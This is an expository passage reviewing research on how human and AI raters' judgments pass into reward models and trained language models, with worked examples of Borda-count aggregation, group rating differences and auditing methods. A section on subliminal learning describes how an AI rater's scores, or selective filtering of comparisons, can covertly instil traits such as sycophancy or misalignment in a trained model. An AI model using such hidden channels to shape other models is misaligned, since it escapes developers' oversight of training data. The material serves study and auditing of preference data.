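With the same 20 models, training once on each of ten groups' documents gives a far more precise answer than training ten times on one document. But with only one run per document, researchers can't separate variation due to the writers from variation due to training. Using five groups with two runs each would be a little less precise, but it would let researchers separate the two.

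Huang and colleagues used the same seed for both models, but this does not remove chance. Once two constitutions lead to different labels, the training runs diverge, and another seed might produce a larger or smaller gap. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) used three seeds for each of two datasets, a constitutional one and a control with a similar form but different subject matter. Comparing the two at each seed shows whether a difference persists. Repeating training with several seeds is uncommon because fine-tuning large models is expensive, according to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which also used three seeds to measure how training randomness affects models' biases.

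### What researchers have tried so far

No published study appears to have run this whole experiment. Huang and colleagues come closest, but they used one document per side and one training run per document, so they could not estimate how much results vary between writers or between training runs.

Other studies cover more documents but don't train models on them. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), AI agents drafted 40 constitutions containing 627 clauses. Each model family emphasized different themes. DeepSeek's models wrote many clauses on "existential integrity", while models from Z.ai, another Chinese developer, focused on freedom of thought and expression. So if people use AI to help draft a document, their choice of model may affect the document. The experiment does not show how much documents written by different groups of people would differ.

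Anthis and colleagues measured something narrower, the influence of one participant on a group's text. In 5,947 simulated budget discussions, they randomly varied how each agent argued, when it spoke and which model it ran on. Their measure compares the budget that the represented person wanted with the group's final one:

similarity = 100 − half the sum of the differences between the two budgets

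If a person wanted to split the money 40/30/20/10 and the group settled on 25/25/25/25, the differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80. People got closer to what they wanted when they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or state figures. Telling agents to argue more analytically made no clear difference. Agents had more influence when they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5.

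These results suggest that a group's document may reflect its most forceful members more than its average member. Researchers could test this with real groups of rule writers by randomizing the speaking order or who writes the first draft. The represented people were simulated, so these effects may differ in size for human writers.

Beltoft and colleagues also used simulation to test whether people acting in bad faith could take over a public drafting process. Their process withstood bad faith from 50% of citizens, provided that 75% of the smaller deliberating body had good intentions. This result depends on how the simulation represents intentions, and the simulation involved no trained model.

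### Where the comparison with courts breaks down

Random assignment shows what changes when a member of group B rates an item instead of a member of group A, but, as with judges, it doesn't show that the group's defining attribute caused the change. Although a developer deciding whom to hire may not need to know the cause, anyone predicting new recruits' labels does, because the recruits may share the attribute but not whatever else produced the difference.

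The people on a rating platform are also not a random sample of their groups. They chose to sign up, passed the company's tests and kept working. If a company hires only people who agree with its researchers, even a perfectly randomized experiment might find little difference between liberals and conservatives, because hiring has already removed those who would have disagreed. Judges are selected too, but they are the people whose decisions matter in a study of courts. Researchers who study raters often want conclusions about a wider population, so they should recruit through several channels and check whether the result changes.

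The mix of items can also change how people judge each one. Experiments usually assume that a decision about one case doesn't depend on what happened in others. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) questions this assumption, using an experiment in Wisconsin where one judge saw a computer's risk score only for even-numbered cases.

If a judge follows such scores only when they accompany more than 60% of cases, an experiment that shows them in half the cases would find no effect. But if the court adopted the scores for every case, the judge would always follow them. Raji and Liu also model judges who follow the scores less after seeing many warnings of high risk or many mistakes. They show mathematically how such habits would distort an experiment, but not how common the habits are.

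A rater's label for one item could depend on the other items they see. Someone who has just read 20 violent posts may find an insult mild, and someone who sees an AI's suggested label on half the items may treat it differently from someone who sees it on all of them. Researchers can measure this by randomly assigning raters to different mixes of items, then randomly assigning the items within each mix. The model by Mignemi and colleagues also estimates how the previous case affects the current rating, and how sharply a rater distinguishes between cases as a session goes on. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk raise the related problem that if working conditions change a person's labels, a rater's effect measured one week may not hold the next.

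Raters also respond to how a platform scores them. On X, volunteers rate the Community Notes that other users write to add context to posts. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) studied 1,202 early users after X introduced Rating Impact, which scores these raters. Their helpfulness ratings became less closely linked to whether a note matched their usual viewpoint. Users, especially those in the minority viewpoint group, also engaged less with controversial topics.

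The study was observational, so other changes on the platform may have contributed to the result. But if companies reward raters for agreeing with others, an experiment could underestimate how much raters' private judgments differ. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning raters to different pay and scoring rules.

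## Whether differences between raters survive training

Differences between two groups of raters affect users only if the finished model reflects them. Training can enlarge a difference, as in the earlier example where a narrow lead in the ratings became a near-certainty in the output. It can also erase one, because it pools many people's choices and must resolve their disagreements.

### How a reward model settles disagreements

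Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context". It includes the rater's identity and the question the rater was trying to answer. They proved that a reward model fitted to such data ranks answers by their Borda count, a long-established voting rule:

Borda count of an answer = its average share of wins against the other answers

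The proof assumes unlimited data in which raters compare every pair of answers equally often. Fitting adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its win rate in the data. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate, so the answer that wins most often gets the highest score.

This can override the majority. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

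| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most raters prefer A to either B or C, but B gets the highest score because nobody ranks it last. The best-fitting scores put B 0.305 above A. With a β of 0.1, training would shift even odds between A and B to about 21 to 1 in favor of B. Without C among the candidates, A would have scored higher than B.

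Raters who prefer A could also make it win by falsely claiming to prefer C to B. If they all did so, B's average would fall to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences, although a rater would need some idea of what the others want.

The Borda count can also conflict with the average benefit. In an example from the same paper, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on the choices of its customers, most of whom are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Suppose information about the grant takes 1 point of benefit from each of the 80% who are well off and gives 10 points to each of the other 20%. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2 points, but 80% of the choices go against the information. Even if raters chose less consistently when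 little was at stake, as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, only 42% of choices would favor it.

A better algorithm can't solve this with comparisons alone. If the low-income students gained 2 points instead of 10, the average benefit would be −0.4. Raters who always pick what they prefer would still make the same choices, so the two cases would produce the same data.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version of this result. It also shows that direct preference optimization follows the Borda count, so skipping the reward model doesn't help. Knowing which comparisons came from the same person allows a partial correction. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) argues that developers need preferences among three answers instead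 of two.

The result also depends on which answers raters see. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, two equally large groups disagree about two answers. Raising a third answer's share of the candidates from 2% to 4% reverses the model's ranking of the other two, even with unlimited data.

Some reversals matter little. In another example from the same paper, one group strongly favors long summaries, another strongly favors short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. The medium summary gets the top score, but by the paper's figures it wins only 50.3% of comparisons with either alternative. With a β of 0.1, training would favor it by odds of 1.14 to 1.

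Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the ranking matches the average benefit when the variation between raters is random and of the same kind for every answer. Ordinary inconsistency therefore harms the ranking little, but disagreement about particular answers can change it. The Borda count also has the advantage of limiting the influence of a few people with extreme preferences.

### Predicting a range of scores

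Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to predict a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single one. In one version, the reward model predicts a mean μ and a spread s:

P(answer 1 preferred) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

The function Φ turns a number into a probability, much as σ does. An answer that some raters love and others hate gets a large spread. Another version predicts a probability for each of several fixed scores, so the distribution can take any shape.

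Developers can then rank answers cautiously, by a score near the bottom of each answer's range. Suppose answer 1 has a mean of 1.0 and a spread of 0.5, and answer 2 has a mean of 1.5 and a spread of 1.5. Answer 2 has the higher mean, but the cautious ranking favors answer 1, which has a 99% chance of scoring above −0.2. The same threshold for answer 2 is −2.0.

The researchers tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which raters judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The reward models received no label showing which criterion applied to each pair. The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The table shows results for the version with fixed scores.

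| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, ranked by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, ranked cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came entirely from the cautious ranking. A model that predicts a range of scores can also help detect mixed data. In the version that predicts a mean and a spread, differences between answers explained 89% of the variance in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the researchers combined the two datasets.

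This shows that something is missing from the data, but not what. A wide range could mean that raters fall into two groups with different views, understood the question differently, or were careless.

### Models trained on different groups' ratings

Ali and colleagues tested directly whether a different rater pool produces a different model. They recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person rated five prompt-response pairs drawn at random from 1,761, so each pair had about three raters.

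The prompts were about gender. The answers came from a model without safety filters, and the researchers sometimes told it to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person, or to promote equality. The answers therefore probably differed more in values than candidate answers ordinarily do, so differences between groups of raters had a good chance of appearing.

Participants rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that each answer was toxic, helpful, sensitive, emotionally aware or biased by stereotypes. The study reports group differences as percentages, for example that men rated answers "18% less toxic" than women did. These percentages are changes in the odds of a higher rating, not in the rating itself. The last column of the table converts them into a more familiar form, assuming that 40% of the comparison group agree with the description of the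 answer.

| Raters | Quality | Change in odds | If 40% of the comparison group agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, compared with women | Toxicity | −18% | 35% |
| Men, compared with women | Stereotyping | −21% | 35% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Emotional awareness | +27% | 46% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Sensitivity | +28% | 46% |
| Black raters, compared with White raters | Emotional awareness | +44% | 49% |
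| Black raters, compared with White raters | Sensitivity | +58% | 51% |
| Aged 51–60, compared with 18–30 | Helpfulness | −41% | 28% |

Chance is unlikely to explain all of these effects. Ali and colleagues estimated 70 of them, and seven reached this level of significance, where fewer than one would be expected to by chance. Ratings by Americans and Germans did not clearly differ on any of the five qualities. Raters within each group also disagreed a lot. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement about toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters.

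The researchers then used direct preference optimization to train seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group's ratings at a time. The two groups in each comparison supplied equal numbers of ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers from 0 to 1 for toxicity and marked each answer yes or no for emotional awareness.

| Ratings used in training | Quality scored | Average difference |
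|---|---|---|
| Liberals' instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White raters' instead of Black raters' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Women's instead of men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |

The first figure means that about five more answers in every 100 counted as emotionally aware. All three differences were statistically significant across the seven models, but they were clear only in the quality the raters had judged. Training on women's toxicity ratings did not clearly affect emotional awareness, and training on liberals' or White raters' ratings of emotional awareness did not clearly affect toxicity.

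### Why generous raters could produce lower-scoring models

Conservative and Black raters saw more emotional awareness in the answers, but models trained on their ratings showed less of it. This can happen because the training method learns from pairs of better-rated and worse-rated answers, which don't reflect how strictly a group rates overall.

Generous ratings can hide differences between answers when they reach the top of the scale. Suppose a strict rater gives a warm answer 5 and a polite but cold one 3, while a generous rater gives both 5. Only the strict rater's scores show that the warm answer is better. Women were stricter about toxicity, and liberals and White raters were stricter about emotional awareness. In all three comparisons, the model trained on the stricter group's ratings scored better.

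Another possibility is that the groups understand emotional awareness differently and GPT-4o-mini scores it more as liberals and White raters would. If so, Black raters might have found the model trained on their own ratings more emotionally aware. Ali and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini against two human experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement, but two experts can't represent each group's view. Asking members of both groups to score the finished models' answers would help distinguish between the explanations.

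The results also come from few people. Only 138 participants were Black, so each model in that comparison could learn from at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. All seven base models learned from the same raters, so their agreement doesn't show whether another sample of Black and White raters would give the same result. Training models on two random halves of one group would help test this. If those models also differed by 0.04, the original difference would be better explained by variation between individuals than by group membership.

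### Whether traits pass through neutral content

Ali and colleagues' raters judged qualities on which people openly differ. A rater's traits might also reach a model through choices unrelated to those traits. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model could pass a preference for owls to another through lists of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning.

AI raters can pass on traits in a similar way. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), training a model on the choices of an AI rater with a favorite animal made the model favor that animal more, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers made it favor the animal less. A second round of training sometimes strengthened the effect. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that an AI rater's scores can also pass on traits. In one of its setups, the rater was a copy of the model in training,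 with an added instruction to love a particular animal.

A developer can even pass on a trait without changing any labels, simply by choosing which comparisons to keep. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used a method that gives each comparison a weight:

weight = model's lean towards the preferred answer with an added instruction − its lean without it

If the instruction is to flatter the user, the comparisons with the highest weights are those whose recorded choice a flattering model would favor most strongly. The researchers used these weights to select 25,000 comparisons from a pool of 740,000. Training other models on the selected comparisons made them more sycophantic, or more misaligned when the researchers used a different instruction. Whoever filters a dataset could therefore affect the model's character without changing any rater's choice.

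Evidence that models pick up people's traits from neutral content is much weaker. Two researchers used only PRISM's open-topic conversations to train four copies of a small Qwen model, each on about 600 comparisons by people in a different country (the United States, Britain, Chile or Mexico). They then asked the models up to 2,556 questions from international opinion surveys and compared the answers with those of people in each country.

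No model was reliably closer to opinion in its own raters' country. All four models matched American and British opinion better than Chilean or Mexican opinion, including the two trained on Chileans' and Mexicans' choices. That pattern probably came from the base model, whose leanings can persist after training on far more preference data than was used here.

The two models differed slightly in style. The one trained on Americans' choices used more colons and the one trained on British choices used more question marks, but only 3 of 22 features differed reliably. A classifier correctly identified which model had written a text 53% of the time, which is indistinguishable from guessing. Because only one model was trained per country, even the difference in colons could be due to chance variation in training.

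This null result doesn't rule out a small effect, because the model had only half a billion parameters and 600 comparisons is very little data. But there are reasons to expect less transfer from people than from AI raters. An instruction to love owls affects everything an AI rater does, whereas nationality is only loosely related to which answer a person prefers. Some forms of subliminal learning also seem to require that the rater and the trained model share a base model, which is impossible when the rater is a person.

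### What a reward model remembers about its raters

A reward model can fit a rater's choice by learning a general rule or by memorizing that particular comparison. Only general rules carry over to the new answers that it scores during training. Verhoeven and colleagues measured the two separately with PRISM and Community Alignment. They trained a small reward model 25 times on different parts of each dataset, so that every comparison was in the training data 20 times and absent 5 times. Then

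memorization = chance of the right choice when trained on the comparison − chance when not trained on it

If a reward model gets a comparison right 90% of the time when trained on it and 55% of the time when not, the score is 35 points. The researchers split the data by rater, so a model that was not trained on a comparison was also not trained on any other choices by the same rater.

The models could get most comparisons right without memorizing them. They had learned to favor long answers and answers that did what the user asked, but they applied these rules too widely, so they had to memorize cases where a rater preferred a refusal or a very short answer. When a rater likes brevity, the model therefore memorizes those particular choices but may still favor longer answers elsewhere.

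Raters' traits explained little about which PRISM comparisons the reward models memorized. The language model that wrote each answer mattered more, because the reward models recognized the style of popular language models and had to memorize the exceptions. Rater traits mattered more in Community Alignment, but mainly because of the recruitment wave that brought in less educated participants.

Accuracy tended to be moderate on comparisons involving politically charged answers, whether or not those comparisons were in the training data. One would expect this if raters disagree and the model has no information about who is choosing.

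These findings are correlations, and the individual scores are noisy because each comparison was left out of only five runs. A reduced version of the experiment with a larger Llama model led to the same conclusions.

### How the differences compare with other choices

Ali and colleagues also trained models on toxicity ratings from all participants, combined using five aggregation rules. They compared each trained model with the same model before training. The label counts in the table are estimates based on the study's design.

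| Aggregation rule | Labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | about 250 | −0.039 |

The −0.035 for gender is a difference between two trained models, so the fair comparison is with the difference between two rules for handling ratings, and setting it beside −0.242 would be misleading. Keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 0.084 more than taking a majority vote did, which is more than twice the effect of using women's ratings instead of men's. It lowered toxicity by 0.203 more than keeping only unanimous ratings did, nearly six times the gender effect.

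The rules left different amounts of data. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of answers, so requiring unanimity discarded most of the dataset, which alone might explain its weak result. But the amount of data can't explain why majority vote did worse than averaging, because both left the same number of labels. Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, while majority vote did little better than using one person's rating. With about three raters and a five-point scale, a majority vote often has no winner, and the researchers broke ties at random, which may explain its weaker result.

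Using the five-point scale instead of reducing it to two options lowered toxicity by a further 0.044. When the researchers trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, direct preference optimization lowered toxicity by 0.139 more than GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

The group differences that survived training in this study were small, between 3.5 and 4.9 points out of 100, and appeared only in the quality that raters had judged. Those figures come from replacing one group completely with another. If the effect is proportional to a group's share, raising the share of women from 50% to 60% would lower toxicity by only about 0.35 points. The effect could be much larger on prompts where raters are almost evenly split, as in the earlier example of two groups.

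Nobody has published a similar test at the scale of a commercial model. Commercial training uses more ratings, which would make a group's shared preferences easier to learn, but it also has more stages in which those preferences could fade. In the work by Buyl and colleagues, raters' priorities faded between the reward model and the language model.

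## Tracing judgments in a finished dataset or reward model

Most auditors receive a dataset that somebody else collected, or a reward model without its dataset, and usually little information about the people behind either. They can't assign items to raters or order a second training run, but they can try to work out from a dataset which qualities the raters favored. If they have a reward model, they can score any text with it and see whose opinions the scores resemble.

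### What the texts are about and what raters chose

One kind of audit sorts a dataset's texts by the values they express. For *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) searched nine journals, mostly in philosophy and ethics, for papers on human values and grouped the results into seven categories, such as "information seeking" and "justice and rights". Five researchers then assigned a category to each of 6,501 texts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. In a trial on 200 texts, their agreement was 0.85, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team trained a classifier on these labels and applied it to all of HH-RLHF and two other datasets. When people checked 500 of its results, 84% were correct.

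Of the hand-labeled texts, 37% were about information seeking, 31% about wisdom and knowledge, and only 3% about justice and rights. Obi and colleagues conclude that the data underrepresent civic and social values. But in HH-RLHF, the classifier's results were almost the same for the answers that raters accepted and those they rejected.

| Category | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% |
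| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% |
| Justice and rights | 1.76% | 1.76% |

If raters had favored answers that expressed one of these values, its share would be higher among the accepted texts. The categories seem mostly to describe what users asked about. For example, one text counts as information seeking because the user wants to know where to get a flu vaccine.

The classifier also read at most 128 tokens of each text. The two versions of a conversation in HH-RLHF are identical until the final answer, so in longer conversations the classifier may never have read the part that differed. In the other two datasets, the researchers analyzed only one answer per question, so there was no choice between answers to explain.

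Reading the texts by hand uncovered some troubling items. In one, a user asked how to make society less beneficial to women, and the accepted answer suggested redefining the word "woman". But the label shows only that a rater preferred this answer to the alternative, which may have been worse.

### Rules that predict the choices

To learn about the choices themselves, an auditor has to compare accepted answers with rejected ones. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, do this by running constitutional AI backwards. They start with the choices and look for a short list of rules that would reproduce them:

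1. A language model sees two answers and the rater's choice, and proposes rules that could explain it, such as preferring the more polite answer.
2. Software groups rules that mean nearly the same thing.
3. The researchers keep one rule from each group, picked at random.
4. For each comparison, a language model decides which answer each rule favors, or that the rule is irrelevant. The researchers count how often the result matches the rater's choice.
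5. They drop rules that don't help or seldom apply, and rank the rest by correct minus incorrect predictions.

A language model that sees only the final list then tries to reproduce choices that played no part in making it.

On AlpacaEval, a general dataset of 648 comparisons, GPT-4o already agreed with most of the raters' choices without any rules, leaving little room for improvement. The researchers therefore reversed every label. With rules derived from 65 reversed comparisons, GPT-4o matched the reversed labels on 66% of 65 new comparisons, compared with 27% without the rules. So the method can recover rules that the model would not follow by default.

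Different lists of rules can fit the same data, however. Suppose raters choose the more detailed answer 80% of the time, and the more detailed answer is also the longer one in 90% of pairs. A rule that favors longer answers would then match the raters' choices in 74% of pairs (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%). In a sample of 65 comparisons, the two rules would disagree on only six or seven, too few to tell which one the raters followed. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several lists may fit equally well, and that the raters may not have used any of the listed rules.

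Explaining a group's choices is harder still. The researchers took 30 PRISM comparisons in which people from one region had chosen a Mistral model's answer, and 80 in which people from another region had rejected a Llama model's answer. The resulting rules suggested that the first region liked concise answers and the second wanted more detail. But people chose Mistral's answer in all 30 of the first comparisons, so any trait that distinguished its answers from other models' would predict their choices, whether or not they cared about it. A fairer test would include comparisons in which people rejected Mistral's answer, and choices by people from other regions.

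### Features that nobody specified

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) look for differences between the paired answers before considering which one was chosen. They convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtract one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to describe these differences with 32 features, about four of which apply to a typical pair. A language model is given five strong examples of each feature and generates a name for it. The researchers keep the feature only if its name predicts where it appears in other pairs. They then estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant.

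Because the early steps don't use the raters' choices, they can show which preferences a dataset can measure. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked people to have conversations about values. In PRISM, the answers differed mainly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question. In Community Alignment, where the researchers had asked a model for diverse answers, the answers differed more in content.

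Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. On average, using the features to predict choices improved on chance by about two thirds as much as using a reward model. The table shows some of the results. LMArena is a public website where users compare models.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
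| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 points |

LMArena users often chose an unsafe answer over a correct refusal, whereas HH-RLHF raters tended to prefer the refusal. A developer who mixed the two datasets would train on contradictory judgments.

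An experiment confirmed that the LMArena labels affect reward models. The researchers reversed up to 1,000 labels for which the refusal feature was strongest and trained the same kind of reward model again. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its other scores stayed about the same.

The sustainability result shows why raters' values shouldn't be inferred directly from features. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that raters care little about the environment, and 75% of Community Alignment's raters describe themselves as center or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to penalize sustainability where it is relevant.

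Raters' own explanations give some support to the method. In a sample of 5,000 Community Alignment comparisons, 60.4% of explanations matched at least one feature that applied to the pair, while 33.3% matched at least one of an equal number of features that did not apply. People don't always know why they chose something, so even a perfect method would not match every explanation.

### Whether a profile reveals the raters

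An accurate profile of what raters favored may still fit many kinds of rater. In the MultiPref dataset, human experts, human non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo all labeled the same comparisons. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, used about 10,000 of them to measure how closely each kind of rater's choices followed particular traits. An AI rater first decided which answer showed more of each trait. The researchers then calculated

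strength = agreement with the choices beyond chance × share of pairs where the trait applies

The result ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative number means raters tended to reject the trait. Each human group had two sets of labels, so the table gives both figures where they differed.

| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
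| More formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |
| More concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |

All three kinds of rater favored the same traits, with small differences in strength. In a sample from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena), the strength for verbosity was only 0.16, so the difference between datasets was larger than the difference between experts and GPT-4 Turbo on identical items. An auditor who found a strength of 0.37 in an unfamiliar dataset could not tell whether people or a language model had labeled it.

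Measures of discretion have the same limit. Buyl and colleagues present their measures as a way to learn what a model is aligned to, and leave the question of who it is aligned to for other research.

### Giving a reward model an opinion survey

Reward models can be audited without their training data, for example by scoring the whole vocabulary. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, instead gave seven open reward models multiple-choice questions on which people's opinions differ. Each model scores every possible answer to a question, and a standard formula, softmax, turns the scores into shares:

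share of an answer = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all the answers

If "agree", "unsure" and "disagree" score 2, 1 and 0, their shares are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Elle then compares these shares with the answers that a group of people gave. Suppose the group's answers split 50%, 30% and 20%. For ordered answers like these, the distance is the sum of the gaps between the running totals:

|0.665 − 0.50| + |0.910 − 0.80| = 0.275

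The largest possible distance with three answers is 2, so agreement is 1 − 0.275/2, or 0.86. For answers without a natural order, Elle uses a different distance, also scaled so that 1 is a perfect match.

In Elle's tests, reward models' agreement with PRISM respondents as a whole ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for a model built on the 7-billion-parameter Pythia. Agreement varied more across reward models than across the groups of people she compared them with.

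The models' rankings of groups were more consistent. Elle used OpinionQA, a set of 493 questions from American opinion surveys, with answers from 60 demographic groups. The average correlation between two models' rankings of the groups was 0.67. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.42 for education and 0.30 for ethnicity. For citizenship it was 0.05, which is the result if five models rank citizens and noncitizens one way and two the other. Elle reports that the models agreed most with people from the American South with less formal education.

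Some of these results could come from how far apart a model's scores are. If the scores in the example were 4, 2 and 0, the model would rank the answers in the same order, but its agreement with the group would fall from 0.86 to 0.72. A model that gave every answer the same score would reach 0.85 without favoring any opinion.

The same problem affects the ranking of groups. A model that scores all answers equally would score 0.95 on agreement with a group split 40/30/30, but only 0.70 with one split 70/20/10. Groups whose members disagree could therefore rank high with any model that has weak leanings. This might help explain why groups with more extreme political views ranked low in Elle's results. An auditor could test this by checking how much of the ranking a hypothetical model with equal scores reproduces.

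The reward models differed more in how they treated stereotypes. One test offered a stereotyped answer, an unstereotyped one and "unknown". Beaver never gave "unknown" the highest score, while a smaller Pythia model tended to score it highest.

### Searching for the closest raters

*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) compares a model with individual raters before grouping the raters. The study used four small language models, not reward models, to label posts for hate speech, offensiveness, violence or unacceptability.

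Lai and colleagues score each human label by how much it differs from the model's prediction. A rater's profile consists of the three quartiles of that rater's scores, the values that divide them into four equal parts. The model's profile, which they call the "ghost annotator", comes only from posts where the model gave a label that no human rater had chosen. They then find which raters' profiles are most similar to it.

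Lai and colleagues' group results come from one dataset about offensiveness, with about 32 raters per message. If similarity to the model were unrelated to demographics, about 25% of each group would be in the quarter of raters closest to the model. When the model's profile came from any of three other datasets, this share was lowest for men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa (21% to 22%) and highest for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania (28% to 29%). The figures were nearly the same for all four models. Lai and colleagues suggest that a bias in the models' pretraining text is responsible.

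The evidence for this is weak. There were 169 young men from sub-Saharan Africa, so chance alone would typically move their share by about 3 points. The researchers compared ten groups, and one had to come last. The four models' agreement adds little evidence because they were all compared with the same people. When the model's profile came from the same dataset as the raters, the share for these men ranged from 13% to 27% across models. The nearly identical figures in the other cases could mean that the measure hardly depends on the model.

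The profile also seems to discard the direction of disagreement, so a rater much stricter than the model could have the same quartiles as one much more lenient.

### Why resemblance does not establish origin

Even if an audit proved that a reward model's scores matched one group best, that group might not have supplied any labels. According to the model card *Starling-RM-7B-alpha*, Zhu, Frick and colleagues trained Starling, one of Elle's seven models, on Nectar, a dataset based on GPT-4's preferences. They warn that Starling is likely to share GPT-4's biases, including a preference for longer answers. If Starling's scores match the opinions of less educated Southerners, it isn't because such people compared the answers in Nectar.

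Human judgment could still have reached Starling indirectly, through GPT-4's training or through the chat version of Llama 2, on which Starling is built. The scores alone don't show which of these sources produced a resemblance.

A resemblance is also weaker evidence when it is common. Suppose 80% of reward models trained on a group's labels would match that group best, but so would 60% of models trained on other labels. If an auditor started with a 50% chance that the group supplied the labels, a match would raise it only to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or 57%. Elle's models came from several developers, yet they ranked the groups similarly. Elle treats this consistency as a reason for concern about whom reward models represent. It may be, but it also makes the ranking less useful for identifying whose labels trained a particular model.

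An auditor can also make the opposite mistake and rule out the people who supplied the labels. Community Alignment's labels count against sustainability even though most of its raters lean center or left, so comparing a reward model trained on these labels with an opinion survey could wrongly suggest that they came from other people.

Auditors can reduce both risks by testing the base model as well. If it already matched the group before reward training, the new labels probably didn't cause the match. Auditors can also test their method on reward models trained on known groups' labels, such as separate models for women's and men's ratings, and count how often it identifies the right group. Findeis and colleagues tested their method, Inverse Constitutional AI, in a similar way. They created comparisons from known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, and the method often recovered rules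 close to the originals.

### Records that would close the gap

Better statistics can't replace missing records. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that outsiders can't check whether a model's behavior matches the instructions its raters received, because companies keep their data closed. The table lists records that would help an auditor trace judgments to their source.

| Record | What an auditor could check |
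|---|---|
| An anonymous ID for each rater, kept across items | Whether a difference is a lasting habit or noise |
| A log of who was offered which items, and when | Whether raters judged comparable items |
| Every answer shown, and the model that wrote it | Which preferences the raters were able to express |
| The source of each label, including any AI rater's version and instructions | Which labels came from people |
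| Individual ratings before aggregation, and a list of exclusions | Whether combining or filtering removed a group's view |
| Every version of the guidelines, with dates | Whether labels changed when the instructions did |
| The authors of each rule, and the proposals they rejected | Whose judgment the rule reflects |
| The base model and its version | Which leanings existed before reward training |

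Raters in the Community Alignment dataset generally preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs. Because the dataset links each choice to a rater ID, Movva and colleagues could estimate that 18% of raters had the opposite preference. Without the IDs, those raters' choices would have looked like random departures from the general preference.

Dated guidelines and assignment logs would be especially useful together. If a company changed its definition of harassment on a known day, an auditor could compare the same raters' labels on similar items just before and after. A sudden change would suggest that the labels reflect the rule writers' judgments, while differences between raters that persisted under both definitions would suggest the raters' own.

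Some of these records could compromise raters' privacy. A persistent rater ID lets anyone with the data collect all of one person's choices, and choices about abortion or religion can reveal that person's beliefs. A company that buys ratings might use this information to avoid raters whose politics it dislikes.

Removing raters' names is not enough to keep them anonymous if the data include their backgrounds. Two genders, seven age bands, seven ethnic groups and five levels of education make 490 combinations. If 1,000 raters were spread evenly, each combination would have only about two people, and in a real pool many raters would be the only one with their combination. Prompts and explanations in a rater's own words can also identify who wrote them.

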